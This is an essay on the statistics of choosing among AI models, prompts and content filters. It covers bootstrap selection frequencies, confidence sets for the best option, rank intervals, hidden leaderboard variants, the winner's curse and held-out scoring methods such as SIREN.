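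In the leaderboard study, the organisers could repeat only the final ranking in each resample, not the earlier steps of selection. Research groups had tuned their systems before submitting them, and they could learn from earlier scores because the document leaderboard allowed each group up to two submissions a month. To check for overfitting to the 5,793 public queries, the organisers had every document system answer another 45 whose results did not count. On those queries, the public leader's average rank across resamples was third or fourth, depending on the metric, with the leaderboard's own style of relevance labels. It was fifth or sixth with more thorough labels from a separate evaluation programme, for which some rival systems may have had extra training data. Resampling the public queries could not have revealed this drop, although the ranks are uncertain with only 45 queries, and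 the leader was still among the best five of about forty systems by the leaderboard's own labels.

### Using the frequency to make the choice

Selection frequencies can also serve as the selection rule. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving prompts. A language model groups the errors that a weak prompt causes, then writes new prompts to correct them, giving up to ten candidates. The system draws 20 resamples of a 30-example validation set and selects the prompt that wins the most resamples. Ties go to the shorter prompt.

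Thirty examples are very few for this task. On each of the six benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, the best two of the four initial writing strategies differed by at most one validation example, and on one benchmark all four tied at 80%. Ties within a resample must therefore be common. The published algorithm has a tie rule only for the final count of wins, so it is unclear which prompt gets the win when several tie within a resample.

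Liu and colleagues justify the vote with a bound. If the truly best prompt wins each resample with probability p₁, and p₁ is above one half, the chance of a wrong choice after B resamples is at most

exp( −2B (p₁ − ½)² )

For p₁ = 0.7 this is 20% with 20 resamples and 9% with 30. The mathematics is sound, but it describes only the Monte Carlo error and assumes that the best prompt wins more than half of the resamples. If the best prompt happened to do badly on these 30 examples, it would win fewer than half, and drawing more resamples would make the wrong choice more certain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the assumption for each dataset. Their broader accuracy bound has a selection-error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples multiplied by the number of resamples, as if 20 resamples of 30 examples were worth 600 examples. They present this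 bound as an explanatory framework, not a tight guarantee, and it does not justify replacing new examples with resamples.

A simpler reason to doubt that voting helps is that, with two prompts and many resamples, it nearly always picks the prompt with the higher average, as the ordinary rule does. With more prompts, voting can pick a different prompt from the ordinary rule, partly because similar prompts split the wins. Using only 20 resamples also adds noise. If two prompts would win 40% and 30% of an unlimited number of resamples, the second would still win more of the 20 than the first about a quarter of the time.

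The experimental evidence is mixed. Adding bootstrap selection to GEPA, an earlier prompt optimiser, raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 70.9% to 72.5% in single runs. On a tweet-classification benchmark with 500 test examples, removing bootstrap selection from the full system lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 70.6%. In a separate analysis on the same benchmark, reducing the number of resamples from 20 to one lowered accuracy only to 73.8%, a difference of five examples. With five resamples or fewer, the system chose a long prompt with the higher validation score, and with ten or more it chose a shorter one that scored slightly higher on the test. Liu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the shorter prompt's robustness, but the accuracy differences between numbers of resamples are all within the test's margin of error of 3.8 points.

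This system also resamples only at the vote, after it has used the same 30 examples to decide which candidates to refine and which to discard. Measuring how stable the final prompt is would require rerunning the whole optimisation on each resample, at a reported cost of 10 to 26 dollars per run. Liu and colleagues repeated the optimisation with three other random seeds, and the accuracy on tweets varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. This figure measures the randomness of the search but not the effect of which 30 examples were available.

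### A ranking that survives every resample

Sometimes every resample leads to the same choice. *What Proves You Wrong* compares four language models on proposing research ideas. Each model wrote a proposal for each of 200 contexts (groups of four related papers), and an AI judge compared every pair of proposals for the same context. Resampling whole contexts instead of individual comparisons widened the intervals by up to 27%, but all 10,000 resamples produced the same ranking under both methods. If the true frequency of a different ranking were above 0.03%, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 resamples would be below 5%.

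The selection rule here refits a Bradley–Terry model in each resample. This model gives every option i a strength θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j to

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

It then ranks the options by their estimated strengths. Perfect agreement is unsurprising given the margins. The bottom two models had the smallest relative margin, and one still beat the other 93 times to 46, about four standard errors from an even split by a sign test. If the standard error were 27% larger, the gap would still be more than three standard errors.

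That stability depends on how ambiguous verdicts were handled before the resampling. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and in 250 of the 1,200 comparisons its verdict changed with the order or included a tie. The main ranking excludes these comparisons. Counting them as half a win for each side does not change the ranking in any of 10,000 resamples. Awarding all of them to the lower-ranked model reverses first and second place, and also third and fourth. The ambiguous verdicts are unlikely to all go the same way, but the order within the top two and within the bottom two does depend on how those verdicts are treated. The top two models stay ahead of the bottom two under all three treatments.

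### Deleting the votes that matter most

Random resampling estimates how much a result would vary across samples of the same kind. A different test is to look for the smallest set of observations whose removal would change the result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes (about 0.003%) changed the top-ranked model.

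Trying every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* uses a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry strengths. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refits the Bradley–Terry model exactly to confirm that the order has changed. This check ensures that every ranking reported as fragile is fragile, but the method may miss other fragile rankings.

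For a simple average of right-or-wrong scores, the link between this test and the paired test is easy to derive. If A leads B by g items, removing g + 1 items that only A got right puts B ahead. The share of items to remove is therefore roughly the gap itself, and since the gap is z standard errors,

share to remove ≈ d̄ = z × σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a given level of statistical significance, this share shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of 100,000 independent items and the gap is four standard errors. The leader would win more than 99.99% of random resamples, yet removing about 0.3% of the items would reverse the order.

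This matters for a rule of thumb that Huang and colleagues take from earlier work, according to which a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. Their own comparisons show the difficulty:

| Dataset | Observations | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
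| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| ATP tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Changing the tennis ranking takes the removal of only six matches, and changing the basketball ranking takes 17 games, yet the 1% rule classifies tennis as robust and basketball as fragile. This is because a fixed percentage requires more removals in a larger dataset. Comparing Chatbot Arena with MT-bench is more informative, because MT-bench needs far more removals despite having far fewer votes. The study suggests that MT-bench's carefully written questions and expert judges may explain this, but a wider gap between the top two models would have the same effect.

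In the Chatbot Arena case, the two kinds of test probably agree. A random resample omits about 37% of the votes, so if the lead depends on two of them, the top two models should each win close to half of the resamples. For larger leads the tests can disagree, in which case the random version describes what would happen with a fresh set of votes. In the ten-family example, removing 13 well-chosen prompts, or 6.5% of the test, is enough to put filter B ahead, while removing whole families takes three of the ten. Neither figure measures how likely such a loss is.

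Worst-case deletion is more useful for checking the data, because it produces a short list of observations to read. In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to the models in 43rd and 45th place. A stronger model reviewed the answers and judged both votes to be unlike a typical user's preference.

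## Reporting every option that could be the best

Researchers who name one of ten filters the best make nine claims, one for each filter that the winner must beat. If the data support only eight of them, the remaining filter could still be the best. Selection frequencies give some indication of this, but they don't show how many runners-up to take seriously. A confidence set lists every option that the data can't rule out as the best. Near-duplicates cause it little trouble, because filter A and its edited copy A′ would both appear on the list.

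### Multiple comparisons with the best

The usual way to build the list is a method called multiple comparisons with the best. Write d_jk for the average of option j minus the average of option k, and se_jk for the standard error of that paired difference. The analyst then does the following:

1. Draw a resample of evaluation units and recompute the gap between every pair of options, which gives d*_jk.
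2. Centre each resampled gap by subtracting the observed one. The results, d*_jk − d_jk, vary around zero, as the gaps themselves would if all the options were equally good.
3. Divide each result by se_jk, which puts all the pairs on one scale, and record the largest, Q* = max |d*_jk − d_jk| / se_jk.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the threshold c that 95% of the recorded values stay below.
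5. Drop option k if any other option leads it by more than c × se_jk. Keep the rest.

In about 95% of tests, every observed gap will be within c standard errors of the true gap. In all of those tests, the truly best option stays on the list, because no rival is truly ahead of it and so none can appear to be ahead by more than c standard errors. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) applies this rule with participants as the evaluation units.

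Suppose there are five filters, every paired difference has a standard error of 2 points, and every pair of filters is equally correlated. The threshold c is then 2.73, so a filter drops out if another leads it by more than 5.5 points.

| Filter | Average (%) | Points behind A | Most it could plausibly be behind A | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | – | – | 1 to 4 |
| B | 84 | 2 | 7.5 | 1 to 4 |
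| C | 82 | 4 | 9.5 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 81 | 5 | 10.5 | 1 to 4 |
| E | 72 | 14 | 19.5 | 5 |

Only filter E drops out. Testing each pair separately, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, would mean using a threshold of 1.64 and dropping any filter more than 3.3 points behind another, which would leave only A and B. If all five filters were equally good, this rule would wrongly drop any given one about 14% of the time.

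A threshold for all pairs is stricter than necessary for deciding only which option is best. To decide whether D could be the best, the analyst can take the maximum over D's four rivals alone, counting only errors that favour the rivals. This lowers the threshold to 2.16, or 4.3 points, which rules out D as well. The threshold rises slowly with the number of rivals, to about 2.45 for ten and 3.05 for a hundred.

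The lower threshold gives a weaker guarantee when several options tie for best. Each tied option has a 95% chance of being on the list, but the chance that all of them are on it can be lower. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025), which covers random searches over a family of statistical models, defines its confidence sets in this weaker sense.

### Resampling clusters instead of items

When items are clustered, the analyst draws whole clusters in step 1 and uses clustered standard errors throughout. In the ten-family example, filter A led filter B by 6 points, which was 2.9 standard errors when calculated by prompt but only 1.4 when calculated by family. If A and B had been two of five filters, with a threshold of 2.73, an analyst resampling prompts would have dropped B, while one resampling families would have kept it.

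Analysts can also find the threshold without resampling. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software that draws random errors from a normal distribution instead. It needs the options' averages and an estimate of their covariance matrix, which records how the errors in the averages vary together. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, treat the subjects as clusters and estimate this matrix as

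C = [J / (J − 1)] × (1/N²) × Σ_c (T_c − n_c μ̂)(T_c − n_c μ̂)ᵀ

where J is the number of clusters, N is the number of items, T_c lists each option's total score in cluster c, n_c is the number of items in that cluster, and μ̂ lists the overall averages. The squared standard error of any gap is then C_jj + C_kk − 2C_jk. This amounts to Miller's clustered formula for every pair at once, with the same small-sample factor as in the ten-family example.

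### Bounding every rank

The comparisons that produce the list also limit where each option could stand in the full ranking. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed the method for ranking places and school systems. For each option, the analyst counts the options that beat it by more than the threshold and the options that it beats by more than the threshold. With p options in total, the rank lies between

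1 + (number that beat it) and p − (number it beats).

Because the threshold covers all pairs, the intervals are correct for all the options at once with 95% probability. In the table above, the data are enough to rank E last, but not to rank any of the first four filters above another.

Rank intervals can also be used to make a shortlist. A team that plans to test three filters further can keep every filter whose interval includes rank 3 or better. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) derives a set of candidates for the best option, another for the second best and so on, with the stated probability that all the sets are correct at once.

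The analyst can often tighten the intervals by working in steps. After the comparisons with E are settled, only the six pairs among A, B, C and D remain, and the threshold for those is 2.57, or 5.1 points. D is 5 points behind A, so it narrowly stays on the list.

A quicker method is to re-rank the options in every resample and report each option's range of ranks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports these ranges and treats the top systems on its leaderboard as a group that the data cannot separate. Such ranges can be too narrow when options tie. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time when some models tied and 98% of the time when none did. Intervals based on paired tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time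 in both situations.

The leading tier that Xu and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified comes from a looser rule. They compute 80% rank intervals, start a tier with the top model, and keep adding the next model down as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. This gives a reasonable shortlist, but unlike a confidence set, it has no stated probability of containing the best model.

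### How often the reported winner is the best

With real scores, nobody knows which model is truly the best, so researchers have to simulate leaderboards in which they set the true averages. *The Leaderboard Lottery* did this in 2026 with data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. When new prompts were drawn, the reported winner was the truly best model between 0 and 58% of the time. Multiple comparisons with the best, using a paired bootstrap, produced sets of 8 to 35 models that contained the best model at least 95% of the time.

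The paper compares the 0 to 58% with a nominal 95%, but sorting models by score comes with no 95% guarantee. The figure also counts a winner that is 0.1 points worse than the best model the same as one that is 5 points worse. When dozens of models are nearly equal, the best one will often not rank first, and choosing another may make very little difference. The simulations are therefore strong evidence against announcing a single best model, but weaker evidence that people who deploy the reported winner lose much by doing so.

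Researchers who get a set with 35 members may be tempted to add items until only one model is left. The 95% guarantee applies to a single calculation after a number of items fixed in advance, so it no longer holds if they check repeatedly and stop when the result suits them. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and computed rank sets 200 times as the results came in. For sets with a nominal error rate of 5%, at least one statement about rank was false in 30 to 51% of runs.

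Khosravi and Huo propose a method that remains valid however often the analyst checks the results. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets on every item that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is not truly better, the gambler's expected wealth cannot grow, so a large fortune is strong evidence that it is better. The method requires a list of models fixed in advance and, on a finite benchmark, a random order of items. In their experiments with a planned check halfway through the items, the method confirmed about as many comparisons as the strongest conventional method, so researchers who expect to extend a test lose few confirmed comparisons by using it.

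### Variants that outsiders cannot see

Multiple comparisons with the best covers only the options in the table. Developers often test more versions of a model than they publish, and an outsider has no scores for the ones they dropped.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, using data from about two million votes on 243 models. A few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Meta then made one model public, in second place, according to the paper's conference version. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and they disclose this. The researchers also submitted their own private variants to measure the advantage.

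If a company publishes the best of 27 variants, an ordinary paired test of its lead over a rival is too lenient. A Bonferroni correction for 27 comparisons would be safe but might be far too strict, because variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If all 27 were identical, testing them would be no more likely to produce a lucky high score than testing one. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants there were or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand for a given degree of similarity.

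They start from the supposition that none of the company's variants is truly better than the rival. The largest lead is then most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate that case. With scores scaled to have a variance of 1, the probability that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

P(M > m) = E[ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )^k ]

where ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. G is the part of the lead that all the variants share, for example because the rival was unlucky. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining errors are independent, so the k-th power is the probability that all of them stay below m. Averaging over G gives the p-value. The largest k that keeps the p-value at or below 0.05 is the number of hidden variants that the lead can withstand.

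For 27 variants, and a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival, the lead has to exceed these thresholds:

| Correlation between variants | Threshold (standard errors) | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

The ordinary one-sided threshold is 1.64, and the Bonferroni threshold is 2.90 regardless of the correlation. The lowest correlation between any two variants is the one to use, because one unusual variant adds another opportunity for a lucky result even if the others are nearly identical.

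Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average over six benchmarks. They tested 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three passed even the uncorrected test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Kotawala had likewise found 11 of 40 displayed pairs unresolved on a four-task version of the board. Neighbours are bound to be close in a ranking of 395 models, so the board may still separate strong models from weak ones. But ordinary sampling error already undermines most of the 394 claims, so hidden variants are a secondary problem for them.

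Hidden variants do matter for the claim to first place, where the lead was 2.61 standard errors. That lead withstands 11 hidden variants at any correlation. It withstands 27 only if every two variants have a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once the calculation allows for quantities estimated from the same data. In each of the 12 public families of related models that Yang and Chen measured, at least one pair of models had a correlation of 0.79 or lower. The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, though, and nobody has shown that the leader on this board had any hidden variants. The method also assumes a fixed set of variants, so it does not cover a company that uses its benchmark scores to design the next variant.

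### The same variants look different by item and by subject

The correlation between variants depends heavily on the evaluation unit. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen model and scored them on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Across all items, the median correlation between variants was about 0.90. But the ranking score weights the two benchmarks equally, and the smaller GSM8K has far more sampling error, so it contributed about 91% of the variance of the combined score. The variants' correlation was only 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.46 on the combined score.

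When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, that correlation rose to 0.92. The variants tend to do well and badly on the same subjects, and drawing subjects at random raised MMLU's share of the variance from 9% to about 87%. Twenty-seven such variants would be almost as troublesome as 18 independent ones when items are resampled, but nearly interchangeable when subjects are.

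This still didn't support the claim to first place, because resampling subjects also raised the leader's correlation with its rival, from 0.57 to 0.76. The two models share some strong and weak subjects. Subtracting the rival's score removes that shared part, so the rest of each variant's lead depends more on that variant's own luck. The correlation needed to withstand 27 variants rose from 0.69 to 0.86. The lead behind another of the three surviving claims fell from 1.81 to 1.61 standard errors, just below the ordinary threshold, although its bootstrap p-value was 0.0497. An analyst therefore has to use the same evaluation unit for the standard error, the correlation between variants and the correlation with the rival.

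Outsiders would not need these assumptions if developers disclosed their variants. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a few variants at a time, for example three. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of when they fixed the list. An operator with every variant's item scores can add them to the table as extra columns and run the comparisons on all of them. A team choosing a filter or a probe can do the same with its own candidates if it kept the scores of those it abandoned.

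### Whether a long list helps anyone decide

A buyer can deploy only one filter, and a list of 35 doesn't narrow the choice to one. With no other information, the buyer should still take the filter with the highest average, as they would without the list.

Its defenders reply that buyers nearly always have another reason to prefer one option, and that the list shows when they can use it. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* makes this point about statistical models. If a search finds nothing clearly better than a standard model, a researcher may prefer the standard one because it is easier to interpret or to compare with earlier work. Similarly, a buyer who sees filters A to D on the list might choose the cheapest or the fastest.

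That reply is sound only if the buyer also considers how much worse each option could be. Filter D is on the list because the data can't show that it is worse than A, but it could plausibly be as much as 10.5 points worse. A small saving would not justify that risk in a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A study should print the intervals next to the list so that readers can decide how many points they would trade for a lower price.

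An imprecise estimate can also keep an option on the list. If another filter is 8 points behind A but its results vary so much that the standard error of the gap is 4 points, it would stay, while a steadier filter 6 points behind would drop out. Being on the list therefore doesn't show that an option is good, and a long list often means that the test was too small for the number of options.

Adding evaluation units shortens the list, and comparing fewer options can too. Mogstad and colleagues found in their 2020 working paper that they could rank the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States by social mobility with small confidence sets, but the ranking became much less informative when they included every zone. A team that would never buy a filter above a certain price should remove such filters before scoring, because each extra filter tends to raise the threshold for all the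 others. Removing filters after seeing the scores would invalidate the guarantee.

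## Choosing on one part of the data and reporting on another

After choosing a filter, a team still needs to know how often it will fail. Most studies report the same score they used to choose the filter, which on average overstates how well the filter works. Some researchers therefore choose an option on one part of the data and report its score on another. Paired error bars, selection frequencies and confidence sets all concern the choice itself, so a study can combine this practice with any of them.

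### The winner's curse in ten equal filters

Suppose a team tests ten content filters on 200 independent prompts, and every filter has a true failure rate of 10%. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.12 points. Some filters will score below 10% by luck, and the team picks the one with the lowest observed rate. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of ten observed rates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, so the chosen filter's observed failure rate is on average 10 − 1.54 × 2.12 = 6.7%.

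Filters that face the same prompts usually share part of their error, and the shared part can't put one filter ahead of another, so it doesn't add to the winner's curse. For k equally good options whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

expected overstatement = m_k × √(1 − ρ) × SE

where m_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. With ten filters and a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from 3.3 points to 2.3, and the winner appears to fail 7.7% of the time.

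| Filters tested | Winner's apparent failure rate, independent errors | Winner's apparent failure rate, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of filters and shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so increasing the prompts from 200 to 800 would halve it.

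*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation with 500 items, where every option had a true score of about 60%. The best score was 1.5 points too high with three options, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with fifty. The paper also compared two equally good systems, one with three prompt variants and one with fifty. The system with fifty had the higher best score in 94% of trials, as expected, since each of the 53 variants is equally likely to come first and 50/53 is 94%. A leaderboard that reports best scores therefore partly ranks teams by how many variants they tried.

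The winner's curse also affects comparisons with a baseline. Suppose the team already uses an eleventh filter with the same true failure rate of 10%, and tests it on the same prompts. If the errors are independent, the winner leads it by 3.3 points on average, with a paired standard error of 3.0 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lead falls to 2.3 points and the standard error to 2.1. The average lead is 1.09 standard errors in both cases, so pairing the scores doesn't help. An analyst who runs an ordinary paired test at the 5% level will wrongly find the winner better than the baseline about 14% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

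An overstated score doesn't mean that the team chose badly. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study experiments in which a company tries several treatments and adopts the best. They separate the error in the winner's score from regret, which is the performance lost by not adopting the truly best treatment:

observed score − winner's true score = (observed score − best option's true score) + regret

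With ten equally good filters, regret is zero because the team loses nothing by deploying the winner. But the team plans for a failure rate of 6.7% and gets 10%.

### Scoring the winner once

A test-set score in a paper can come from either of two practices. In one, researchers tune ten filters on a training set, compare all ten on the test set and report the best result. They didn't use the test items for tuning, but they did use them to pick the winner, so the winner's curse applies in full. In the other, researchers choose a filter on separate validation items and score only that filter on the test set. That score is unbiased, provided the researchers don't look at it and then switch to another filter.

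If the team in the example chooses an option using 100 of its prompts and scores that option on the other 100, the failure rate it reports will be 10% on average, which is the true rate. The standard error rises to 3.0 percentage points because only half of the prompts contribute to the score.

Held-out data also make the ordinary paired test valid, because the team chooses the pair to compare before it sees those scores. With a correlation of 0.5, a one-sided 5% test on the held-out half requires a lead of 4.9 points over the baseline. A test on all 200 prompts, corrected for ten candidates, requires about 5.2 points. Splitting also works even if nobody recorded how many candidates the team tried and dropped.

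A good held-out score doesn't show that the choice was stable. With another 100 prompts, the team would choose a different one of the ten filters nine times out of ten, and its expected held-out failure rate would still be 10%. To measure both the chosen filter's performance and the stability of the choice, a team can set some clusters aside for the final score and resample the rest to calculate selection frequencies.

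### When another split gives another ranking

Researchers in natural language processing had this argument before large language models were common. For years, they compared part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, using one "standard split" of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six published taggers on that split and confirmed the published ranking. Every difference between two taggers was statistically significant.

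They then made 20 random splits, retrained all six taggers on each, and tested each tagger against the next one in the ranking, correcting for the number of splits. Three of the five neighbouring pairs differed significantly in at least 19 of the 20 splits, both on the original data and on OntoNotes, a re-annotated version of much of the same text. The LAPOS tagger's lead over the Collins tagger was significant in all 20 splits of the original data but in only seven of OntoNotes. The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, 0.13 percentage points on the standard split, was the least stable. It was significant in only one random split of the original data and in none of OntoNotes.

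Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger's advantage came from overfitting to the standard split. The evidence for this is mixed. On the original data, Stanford fell behind LAPOS in only two of the 20 splits, which would also fit a small real advantage that is hard to detect at a stricter threshold. On OntoNotes it fell behind in 14, so the case against a real advantage is stronger there. The 20 test sets come from the same articles and overlap, so they are much less informative than 20 new test sets would be.

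How much the split matters can vary between programs that do the same job. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) trained three software libraries to find names in text, using ten random splits. Accuracy varied across splits by 1 to 1.5% for two of the libraries and by 4.2% for the third.

### Keeping related items on one side

Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, and Gorman and Bedrick suspect this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling sentences puts parts of that article in both the training and test sets, so a tagger can learn an article's vocabulary before the test, which researchers call leakage.

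Leakage also affects a choice among finished filters that need no training. Suppose each family of scenarios has 20 prompts, and the team chooses a filter using ten prompts from every family and scores it on the other ten. A filter that happens to suit these particular families will do well in both halves. If the choosing half has h prompts per family, the share of the winner's luck that carries over to the held-out score is

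ICC / [ICC + (1 − ICC) / h]

where ICC is the intracluster correlation of the paired differences. With the value of 0.17 from the ten-family example, the share is 67%. The held-out score would therefore keep two-thirds of the bias that the split was meant to remove. Putting whole families on one side or the other prevents this, though it leaves fewer families on each side.

The same rule applies to every step that learns from data. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes software for small scientific datasets that uses only the training part to fit the scaling, fill in missing values and select variables. If an analyst does any of these on the whole dataset first, the held-out items influence the model.

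A split without leakage can still give an optimistic score, because both parts come from the same collection. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020), a reply to Gorman and Bedrick, reports experiments on seven language tasks. On all seven, models did better on random splits than on new samples of similar text. On one task, a model made 81% fewer errors than a random baseline on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new samples.

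The order of two options could change too. For part-of-speech tagging, adding a final layer that considers neighbouring labels together raised the score from 0.952 to 0.962 on random splits, but lowered it from 0.930 to 0.927 on new text. That text came from Xinhua, a different news agency, so the source may explain some of the change. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets, or deliberately difficult splits if new data are unavailable. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) attributes the disagreement in this debate to experiments with too few languages, datasets, splits and models.

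### Repeating the split

A single split leaves the result dependent on which items landed on which side. Nested cross-validation, the method that Barnard builds on, repeats both the choice and the scoring:

1. Divide the clusters into, for example, five parts, and hold out one of them.
2. Within the other four parts, run a second, inner cross-validation to choose the option.
3. Train the chosen option on those four parts and score it once on the part held out.
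4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation never uses a part of the data to choose the option scored on that part. It takes a lot of computing time, since choosing among 34 probe layers with five outer and five inner parts requires 850 training runs for the inner loop alone. Barnard cites earlier experiments in which ordinary cross-validation inflated accuracy most when there were only a few hundred samples. Nesting removed the inflation but made the estimates more variable.

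The average describes the whole procedure, because each outer round may choose a different layer. Listing the five choices gives a rough idea of how stable the choice is. But any two rounds share three-quarters of the data they choose from, so their choices tend to match more often than choices made on fresh datasets would.

### How SIREN works

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN for studies that use automatic prompt search. The search produces a set of candidate prompts, and the researchers want to report how well tuning worked without rerunning the search many times. The steps are as follows:

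1. Freeze the shortlist. When the search ends, keep K prompts and take a pool of items that the search never used.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, calculate the average score s_k of each prompt and turn the averages into weights, w_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ), where the sum runs over all the prompts on the shortlist.
4. On the other half, calculate each prompt's average score t_k, and combine these into the weighted average Σ w_k t_k.
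5. Repeat the splitting and scoring ten times, and report the mean of the ten results.

The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompt. A very small τ gives that prompt nearly all the weight, while a large τ spreads the weight almost evenly across the prompts. The result is the expected score of someone who picks a prompt at random, using the weights as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this soft selection, in contrast to hard selection, which always takes the top prompt.

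A multiplier bootstrap produces the interval. It calculates how much each item contributes to the final number, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly through its effect on the weights. It then subtracts the average contribution, multiplies each remainder by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. The spread of 2,000 such sums, suitably scaled, estimates the sampling error. An item keeps the same multiplier for every model and search budget, which preserves the pairing between them.

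In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9 to 95.9% of the time. They were almost exactly as wide as intervals from an ordinary bootstrap that repeats the splitting in every resample, and required about 1/38 of the computing time. Going from one split to five narrowed the intervals by 22%, but going from five to ten narrowed them by only another 4%, because extra splits reduce the randomness from how the items are divided but don't add any items.

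The next simulation compared hard and soft selection for two options and 500 items. Hard selection gave intervals with 93.6% coverage when the options were exactly equal, but coverage fell to 89.8%, against a nominal 95%, when one was slightly better. Coverage was lowest when the true gap in accuracy was roughly 4 to 5.5 points, and it recovered at wider gaps. Soft selection kept coverage between 93.7% and 96.0% throughout.

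The interval formula causes this problem. When two options are close, the winner changes from split to split, and each change moves the reported score. The formula misses this variation because it measures how the result responds to tiny changes in the scores, which almost never switch the winner. It therefore underestimates the standard deviation by up to 15%. When the options are exactly equal, switching makes no difference to the score, so there is little error. Zhang and colleagues also tried using soft selection only when more than 10% of the splits disagreed with the majority winner. This raised coverage to 93.5% at the worst gap, but the mixed rule lacks soft selection's mathematical guarantee.

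That guarantee assumes independent items. For clustered items, an analyst would need to keep each cluster whole when splitting the data and draw one multiplier per cluster. The guarantee also treats the shortlist as fixed, so the interval doesn't include the variation from running the search on other training data.

### What SIREN reports on real prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro with eleven open models. They tuned prompts by random search and with DSPy, a framework that writes and tests prompts automatically, using four search budgets. This gave 44 comparisons for each combination of subject and tuner. The table shows how far each way of reporting was, on average, from a common reference, in percentage points:

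| Subject and tuner | Best score on all items | One held-out split | Ten splits, hard selection | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN also agreed with the reference in 167 of the 176 comparisons on whether tuning beat the default prompt, while the best score on all items agreed in 109.

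These results are less decisive than they look because the reference is SIREN's own soft-selection rule, applied to the same scores with 100,000 splits instead of ten. The small differences in the last column mainly show that ten splits are enough to approximate 100,000. The larger differences in the other columns partly reflect the gap between picking the best prompt and picking one by soft selection.

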